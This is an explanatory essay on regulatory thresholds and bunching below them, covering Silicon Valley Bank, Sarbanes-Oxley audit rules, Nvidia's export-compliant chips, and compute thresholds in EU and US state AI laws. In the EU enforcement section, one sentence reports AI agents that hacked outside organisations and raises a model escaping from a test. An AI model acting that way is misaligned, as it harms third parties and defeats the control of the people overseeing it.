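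Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as the technology companies deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 per cent of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than 40 billion dollars, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

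In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision (Federal Reserve, 2023). Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, then the Fed's own supervisors. The review's *Executive Summary* also concludes that the regulatory changes of 2018 and 2019 had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

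The average assets of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company passed 100 billion dollars in June 2021, which put the company in Category IV. It had to send monthly liquidity reports from January 2022, submit a capital plan by April and meet rules on internal liquidity tests from July. Its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024, more than two years after it entered the category. A transition that long suits a bank growing at the average rate of 7.7 per cent a year, which takes more than nine years to double in size, but Silicon Valley Bank had tripled in about two years.

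Supervision also lagged behind the bank's growth. In 2018 the Fed raised the size at which its large-bank supervisors take over from 50 to 100 billion dollars, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. When the large-bank team took over in 2021, the number of supervisors rose from about 8 to 20, but the new team inherited satisfactory ratings and hesitated to lower them so soon. Supervisors also didn't want to appear to impose large-bank standards early, when the rules gave the bank time to prepare.

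The Federal Reserve calculated how Silicon Valley Bank would have fared under the old rules, which applied the full liquidity requirement to any bank with at least 250 billion dollars of assets or 10 billion of foreign exposure. The bank had passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. It would have been about 8 billion dollars short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 14 billion short in February 2023. An extra 14 billion would not have covered the withdrawals of 9 March, let alone the 100 billion more that managers expected the next day, but a visible shortfall might have forced the bank to change course months earlier.

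This calculation assumes that the bank would not have tried to avoid the old rules, but the Fed acknowledges that it might have limited its size and foreign exposure. bankregblog explains in *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* that other banks above 50 billion dollars faced a version of the requirement set at about 70 per cent of the full one. By the Fed's figures, Silicon Valley Bank would have met the 70 per cent version in use since 2019 in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, so applying that version without a transition period would not have exposed a shortfall. The old liquidity requirement might also have made little difference if the bank had kept its foreign exposure below 10 billion dollars.

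The old capital rules would have made the bank count unrealised losses on its available-for-sale bonds, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the required 7 per cent. An earlier Fed stress test might not have helped much either, because the Fed's severe scenarios for 2020 to 2022 assumed very low short-term interest rates. The old rules would also have required the bank to test itself against scenarios based on its own weaknesses. Those tests could have revealed the danger of rising rates if its managers had chosen the scenarios honestly.

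The managers' response to the test that did apply gives reason for doubt. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests. The managers arranged some more funding, but they also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the problem.

### Critics of the Fed's account

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate rises rather than the 2018 reform. Higher rates did cause the losses on the bonds, but they affected every bank, so they don't explain why this bank was so badly prepared.

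Other critics put more weight on supervision. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023) found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and that the transfer to the large-bank team had been ineffective. It also thought examiners should have looked closely at how rising rates affected the bonds. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the risk management requirement still applied after 2018, yet the bank reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

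In 2023, Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, called for an outside investigation because the internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", the ABA Banking Journal reported. After becoming vice chair for supervision in 2025, she commissioned an outside investigation from Starling Advisory Group. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as quick and limited in scope.

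Bowman announced Starling's initial findings on 18 September 2026. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, but were afraid to act without certainty and unsure who had the authority to decide. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, Starling concluded that the 2018 framework had not caused the supervisory delays. Starling also cleared Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the Fed wrote the 2019 rule and left that post in October 2021.

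Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", and the Fed had not released the full report when NBC Palm Springs published *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). A June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already accused Starling of a conflict of interest because Quarles chaired a report the firm published in April.

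Even if Starling is right about the delays, its finding addresses only part of Barr's argument. Supervisors may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to the 2018 law, but the lighter rules still allowed the bank to hold fewer liquid assets. Barr himself cautions in his review that the effects of management, rules, supervision and the economy are hard to separate in a single failure. The evidence that the transition period did harm is stronger for supervision than for the liquidity requirement, because supervisors held back during it.

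### Updating the dollar figures

Bank thresholds fixed in dollars become stricter as prices rise and the economy grows, just as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has. In October 2026 Bowman said the Fed would consider new asset thresholds later that year and a mechanism to adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth. A TD Cowen analyst said in The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* that banks could then expand with the economy without moving into a stricter tier.

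The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already indexed several of its thresholds. In November 2025 it approved a rule under which an auditor must report on a bank's internal controls only if the bank has at least $5 billion in assets, up from $1 billion.

Indexing a threshold moves the notch without making it smaller. British companies bunched below the VAT threshold every year even though it rose with inflation. Adjusting a threshold only every five years could also give banks a new reason to delay growth. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year in cash terms, a threshold of 100 billion dollars would jump to about 128 billion at the first adjustment. A bank with 99 billion in assets a year before the adjustment might hold back until it took effect, whereas annual adjustments would give it room to grow each year.

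### Auditor checks above 75 million dollars

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep accounts accurate. Companies must generally also pay an outside auditor to attest to these controls if their public float, the market value of shares not held by directors and other insiders, is 75 million dollars or more. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has exempted most companies with less than 100 million dollars of revenue from the auditor requirement.

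Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant bunching below several float thresholds that trigger rules on disclosure and internal governance. They estimated the total compliance cost at 4.1 per cent of the median company's market value. Alvero and colleagues' figure for the 10 billion dollar bank threshold can also be read as a loss of value, and it is a tenth as large. The median listed company is far smaller than such a bank, so fixed costs take up a larger share of its value. In the 2024 published version, Ewens and colleagues examined three rules separately and estimated that the least expensive cost 1.2 per cent.

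Companies can reduce their float without shrinking the business, for example by changing their mix of debt and equity, as Columbia Business School explains in its account of the study. Suppose insiders hold $22 million of a company's shares and outsiders hold $78 million. If the company borrows $4 million to buy back shares from outsiders, its float falls to $74 million. Its operations are unchanged and it has misreported nothing, but it has more debt. Companies measure their float on a single day each year, which makes this easier to plan, although a rise in the share price can still push them over the threshold.

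The evidence at 75 million dollars is less consistent than the 4.1 per cent suggests. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds no bunching there before Sarbanes-Oxley, modest bunching from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The study compares company counts with a smooth curve, whereas Ewens and colleagues use the distribution from before each rule began, so their results could differ even with similar data. The decline is still surprising because Congress made the exemption for smaller companies permanent in 2010, giving them more reason to stay below the threshold. New audit standards in 2007 made compliance less burdensome, and companies may also have become used to it. An estimate that pools all these years could therefore overstate the incentive in the later ones.

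The same study warns that researchers can't infer the compliance cost from the amount of bunching alone, because nobody observes what it costs a company to keep its float down. If buying back $4 million of shares is almost free, many companies will do it to avoid even a cheap audit.

### Relief for new listings

The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted many newly listed companies from the auditor's attestation for up to five years after first selling shares to the public. This period starts at the listing and never restarts, whereas under France's five-year rule a firm can renew its relief by shrinking for a year.

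Ewens and colleagues' results support giving relief at this stage. They found that regulatory costs affect a private company's decision to list more than a listed company's decision to leave the stock market. In its brief on the study, the Cato Institute attributes this to upfront costs that companies can't recover. But Ewens and colleagues also found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies, so the relief is unlikely to reverse it.

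The SEC's regulatory agenda, published in September 2025, scheduled an April 2026 proposal to expand this relief and simplify the size categories for listed companies.

The JOBS Act also ends the relief early for companies that grow quickly. A company loses it if its annual revenue passes about 1.2 billion dollars, or once it has been reporting for a year and its float reaches 700 million dollars. By contrast, when Silicon Valley Bank's short-term wholesale funding passed 50 billion dollars in December 2022, the bank became subject to the reduced liquidity requirement but got a new transition period that ran until the last quarter of 2023.

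## Performance limits on exported AI chips

A chipmaker can design a product to fit below a regulatory threshold, whereas a bank has to turn away deposits or sell assets to stay below one. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export AI chips to China if they exceed published performance limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has designed at least four products for China around the limits.

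### Slower links in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits. The first was 4,800 for processing performance, which is speed multiplied by bit length. The Bureau's November 2026 rule uses the same measure. A chip performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for example, reached this limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding memory.

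A chip needed a licence under this rule only if it reached both limits. The Bureau said it would apply a presumption of denial to most applications, so the threshold was a notch at which a chipmaker could lose its Chinese market.

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 scored 15,832 and had a data rate of 900. Nvidia only had to get below one of the limits, so it kept the processing performance the same and cut the data rate to 400. It released the modified A100 as the A800 in November 2022, about a month after the rule, and the modified H100 as the H800 in 2023. The data-rate limit also counted other connections, such as the one to a server's main processor, which partly explains why Nvidia cut the rate so far below 600.

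Slower links matter when many chips train a model together, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Suppose H100s spend 10 per cent of a training run exchanging data over these links. On H800s that part takes 900 / 400 = 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes 12.5 per cent longer. If A100s also spend 10 per cent of the run exchanging data, replacing them with A800s makes the run 5 per cent longer. A buyer would notice the delay but could still train the same model.

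The Bureau took performance figures from the manufacturer's manuals and brochures. But it also covered any chip that someone could program to reach the limits, so Nvidia could not get under them with a software setting that buyers could undo. The slower links were therefore a real change to the chip, whereas some French firms declared 49 employees when they had more.

### Performance density in 2023

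A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the limit on data rates. It kept the processing measure under the name total processing performance (TPP) and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres.

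The Bureau added a density threshold to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer divides an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,400 into four chips of 200 square millimetres. Each has a TPP of 1,600, far below 4,800, but the density is still 8 because performance and area fall by the same proportion. The rule restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four still need a licence. Dividing the original into five chips with a TPP of 1,280 each would put them below the 1,600 minimum, but buyers would then have to connect more chips.

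For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule created two tiers.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |

Chips outside these ranges needed neither. The rule was looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards. These needed neither below a TPP of 4,800 and only a notification above it.

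Nvidia responded with two more products. The RTX 4090D, released at the end of December 2023, is a slower version of the RTX 4090 graphics card. The H20 is a data-centre chip based on the same design as the H100.

| Product | Rule | Limit it stayed below | Product's figure | Original product's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Data rate of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | A100: 600 GB/s |
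| H800 | October 2022 | Data rate of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | H100: 900 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D | October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 | About 4,700 | RTX 4090: about 5,290 |
| H20 | October 2023 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | H100: 15,832 and 19.4 |

The RTX 4090D is about 2 per cent below its limit and the H20 just over 1 per cent below the TPP limit. The RTX 4090D has about 11 per cent less processing performance than the original card, while the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the raw processing performance of one H100. It was therefore much harder to meet the 2023 limits than the 2022 limits without losing much performance.

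Nvidia offset some of the loss with features that the new limits didn't cover. The H20 moves data to and from its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the main version of the H100, and it has the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second links. How fast a trained model produces answers often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was better at running models than its TPP suggests.

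Buyers can also respond to a limit before it takes effect. After the 2022 rule, some companies asked for more time to prepare. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers, and it delayed most of the 2023 changes by 30 days.

### The notification tier

The lower tier of 2023 made the controls more graduated. An exporter could ship eligible chips under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing after notifying the Bureau and waiting through a review of 25 calendar days. If the government did not object, the exporter received a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day. The exporter needed a written purchase order, but one notice could cover several shipments under that order. The exception did not allow sales for military use.

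The notice requirement applied to China, Macau and 21 other countries, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. Exporters could use the same exception for some other destinations without giving notice. In April 2024 the Bureau separated the two uses, and a second exception now covers exports without notice, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024).

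Despite its name, the notification tier worked like a fast licence, because the government could refuse an export. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security also allows only one end user per notice and excludes distributors. These rules suit a server maker with one large customer but are impractical for graphics cards that thousands of people buy from shops.

The guidance doesn't give the number of notices or refusals, but Nvidia's chip designs offer some indirect evidence. The RTX 4090 was a consumer card with a TPP above 4,800, so it was eligible for notification. Nvidia still made a slower card that needed no notice.

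The H20 is a more striking example because Nvidia could have offered twice its processing performance in the notification tier, but kept the chip just below that tier's lower edge, where neither requirement applied. The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres. A chip of that size with a TPP just below 4,800 has a density of about 5.9, slightly under 5.92, and so requires only notification.

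Nvidia may have wanted more certainty than a review of each order could give, since it commits to large production runs long before it knows all its buyers. It may also have expected the government to tighten the rules for the notification tier. A lighter tier did not stop Nvidia from designing chips for the tier below. But two products from one company are weak evidence about graduated rules in general, and Nvidia might have responded differently if the government had no power to block exports after being notified.

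### Licences for the H20 and H200

Staying below the published limits protected the H20 only temporarily. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government cleared the H20 for sale again in mid-2025, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

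On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its much faster H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence, but the Bureau now considers applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The new memory bandwidth limit covers one of the features Nvidia had been free to keep in the H20.

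Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X with a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 20,800, which is less than 1 per cent below the new TPP limit. The government fitted the limit to the chip, which AMD had launched in 2024 and which the rule gives as an example of a chip that qualifies. The chip's closeness to the limit is therefore not evidence of bunching, which requires firms to respond to a limit that already exists.

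The 2026 rule also makes it hard to design new chips around its limits. It covers only products that were already commercially available in the United States when the Bureau published it. The exporter has to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, whereas in 2022 the Bureau relied on the maker's brochure.

Other conditions limit quantity and use. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips, and the applicant must list remote users connected with China or several other countries.

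The Bureau expected the softer policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply if they have a chance of approval. This reasoning fits Nvidia's earlier decision to design around the limit instead of applying for a licence when refusal seemed certain.

Later sales are a poor test of the policy because China restricted them too. Nvidia received its first licence, for a small number of H200s, in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Engadget reported that Nvidia had delivered nothing and that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

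Sales then rose to 2.4 billion dollars in the quarter ending 25 October. That figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

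### From buying chips to renting them

Chinese companies also got around the chip limits by renting restricted chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced US chips as demand fell in China. Import rankings don't show how much of this capacity served Chinese customers, and the commentary suggests that smugglers also took some of the chips into China.

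In its 2023 rule, the Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers to comment on possible customer checks. Its November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold equal to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That rule counts access through intermediaries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the company files with the Bureau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also introduces licences for advanced chips sent to the four South-East Asian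 countries and Brazil, with an exemption for US companies that report their shipments.

### Chip designs as evidence about cloud customers

The cause of Nvidia's response is unusually clear because Nvidia sold the A100 and H100 elsewhere while it offered slower versions in China. No customer would prefer an A800 to an A100 at the same price. Researchers who study French firms or US banks, by contrast, have to estimate what sizes those businesses would have chosen without a rule. But four products from one company aren't enough to estimate what share of companies would respond to a threshold, or how strongly.

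Nvidia also had an exceptionally large incentive to comply. China had provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews, and one redesign could serve every customer there. By contrast, a developer who reduces a training run to avoid a cloud customer check gains only one exemption, and the check usually requires only some paperwork and some loss of privacy. The developer's incentive would be closer to Nvidia's if the check could end in refusal.

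Like Nvidia, a cloud customer can lawfully plan to stay below a published limit. For example, a developer can stop a training run when it reaches a chosen amount of computation. But a chip's specifications are largely fixed when it leaves the factory, and a laboratory can test them, whereas a customer's use of computing grows after the contract begins.

Exporters raised a similar difficulty with the Bureau's separate threshold for supercomputers, which starts at 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) of 64-bit performance within a set physical volume. A buyer could start below the threshold and later cross it by adding machines from another supplier. The Bureau did not require exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China, but expected them to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business. A cloud provider can see more than such an exporter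 because it meters its own customers' use, but it doesn't meter what they rent elsewhere.

Splitting is also harder to detect in the cloud. The Bureau can test the density of each small chip separately, but a cloud provider has to connect a developer's accounts before it can see that developer's total.

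## Training-compute lines in EU and US state AI laws

Nvidia plainly made slower chips in response to export limits. AI developers' responses to compute thresholds are much harder to see because developers seldom publish how much compute they used. The EU imposes extra safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Public estimates show no gap just above the EU threshold, but they are too rough to rule out bunching, and they cover models from before the duties began.

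### Duties on each side of 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a first threshold at 10²³ FLOP of training compute. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, but an unusually versatile model counts even if it is below the threshold.

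The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties in each tier.

| Training compute | Duties of the model's provider |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Usually none under these rules |
| Above 10²³, up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
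| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | All of these, plus: notify the Commission; test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks |

The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. A developer can therefore avoid the duties by keeping a large model out of the EU.

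The increase in duties at 10²⁵ FLOP is larger for providers of free and open-source models. Below the threshold, these providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative. Once a model crosses it, its provider loses these exemptions and takes on the safety duties as well.

Some of the compliance work is organisational and depends little on a model's exact size. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. One of its commitments requires them to divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company whose model is 1 per cent over the threshold needs this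 structure as much as one whose model is at forty times the threshold, although the Commission expects the safety measures to be proportionate to the risk.

### What counts towards the total

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For many large language models, it can instead use

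*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold.

Providers must add most other computation that improves the model, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. If the developer with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data, its total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. On a literal reading of the last exclusion, it could get back below the threshold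 by publishing the data.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can leave far more compute uncounted, because the provider need not include the compute used to train the larger model. A small model could gain abilities from a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still have a reported total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European Commission also allows a margin of error in the estimate, accepting any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that honestly reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.29 × 10²⁵. Within that margin, a provider can bring its estimate below the threshold by choosing favourable assumptions that it can defend. An outsider would struggle to tell this reporting response from an honest error.

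### Modified models and Thomson Reuters

A provider can't reset the compute count by training in stages, because the guidelines treat everything it does after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The one-third rule leaves a gap near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.19 × 10²⁵. The first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so neither would have the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission steps in. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the second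 company a provider.

In *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the information company Thomson Reuters declares 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger of its two models and 1.6 × 10²³ for the smaller, and describes both as well below 10²⁵. The larger figure is consistent with the hardware described in the paper, which was at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, and with a final run of three weeks. At a rated speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the declared total implies that they ran at about 31 per cent of their rated speed, a normal rate.

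The declared figures cover Thomson Reuters' own training. Under the guidelines, the cumulative total also includes the training of any existing model that a provider builds on, and Thomson Reuters started from models in the open Qwen family. The larger Qwen model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If the formula is applied to those 17 billion, Qwen's developer would have had to train the model on about 94 trillion tokens for the combined total to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens, so the claim to be below the threshold is probably right.

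It is less clear whether Thomson Reuters counts as a provider. It does if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train Qwen, which is true if Qwen's developer trained on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. If Thomson Reuters can't find out or estimate Qwen's total compute, the guidelines use a default limit instead. For an original model without systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²², and Thomson Reuters used fourteen times as much. A company that modifies a large model therefore has a reason to find out how much compute was used to train it.

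### Notification, exemption and designation

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to keep checking it afterwards. Many notifications should therefore arrive before the model exists.

With its notification, a provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with evidence such as test scores, but does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it agrees with the provider. This makes the notch smaller for a model just over the threshold, especially as the leading models move further ahead.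 A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might get an exemption but can't count on it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria include the model's test results, its autonomy, its number of users and its impact on the market, which is presumed to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

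*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Its training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but it was among the most capable models in its field. The power covers only general-purpose models, and ESM3 generates proteins rather than ordinary text, images or video, so the Commission would first have to find that it is versatile enough to qualify. Even so, the example shows why a developer can't treat 10²⁵ FLOP as a safe harbour.

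Concealing that a model has crossed the threshold has heavier consequences than being designated below it. A developer designated below the threshold takes on the duties only when the Commission notifies it, whereas one that crossed without notifying the Commission has owed those duties since it crossed and can be fined.

*Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection. Even a complete list would include few models trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would be little help in measuring bunching.

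### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some developers had a reason to release a large model early instead of making it smaller.

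The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply a breach. The EU is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and does not concern the accuracy of anyone's compute figures.

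Checking those figures would be difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that regulators rely on what developers report and have no independent technical means of verifying it. French employers could declare 49 workers for years because no inspector had a reason to check. The Commission has a reason to check compute estimates and can demand the records behind them, but it needs staff to read those records. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Whistleblowers may also help, since the Commission has opened a channel for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

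### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, or starts a run intended to reach that total. The developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

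A developer below the revenue threshold has fairly light duties. It must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments, and report regularly on risks from models it uses internally. It faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's law, and it now uses the same two thresholds.

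When a law sets thresholds for both compute and revenue, a company's incentive to limit a training run depends on its revenue. A start-up with 50 million dollars of revenue that plans a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would avoid few duties by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵. A company with 2 billion dollars of revenue would avoid the full set. Any bunching below 10²⁶ should therefore occur mainly among developers with revenue above 500 million dollars. British companies showed a similar contrast at the VAT threshold, but too few AI developers earn that much for a comparable test.

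The revenue threshold is itself a notch, but probably a weak one. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, it needs $525 million in revenue to be as well off as it was at $500 million. A growing AI company would soon pass through that range. Because the law combines affiliates' revenue, a company also can't avoid the threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary.

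Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that owns stakes in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules for them, favours thresholds based on revenue. One reason for them is that a small company may be able to afford a large training run but not a compliance department. But a company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything, so a company with little revenue can still pose a high risk.

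The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, prefers compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A calendar year's revenue is known only after the year ends. If a company's revenue first passes 500 million dollars in March, California's heavier duties begin the following January. California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds protects small companies but leaves some powerful models with light duties.

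### The jump compared with the cost of training

A threshold discourages larger runs more when its duties cost more relative to the project. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final run for Thomson Reuters' larger model at under 450,000 dollars, or about one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 10 million dollars in chip time, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP around 100 million. The true figures could differ considerably, because pre-training uses chips differently from the later stages of training that Thomson Reuters carried out.

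If the EU's extra duties cost 1 million dollars, they would add about 10 per cent to the computing cost of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. But the final training run is a small part of the total expense. Thomson Reuters spent about 40 million dollars on its whole programme, including staff, experts and experiments, which was roughly 90 times the cost of its final run. The same duties would add 2.5 per cent to a budget of that size. They would matter most to a company that trains a large model cheaply, with few staff and existing methods.

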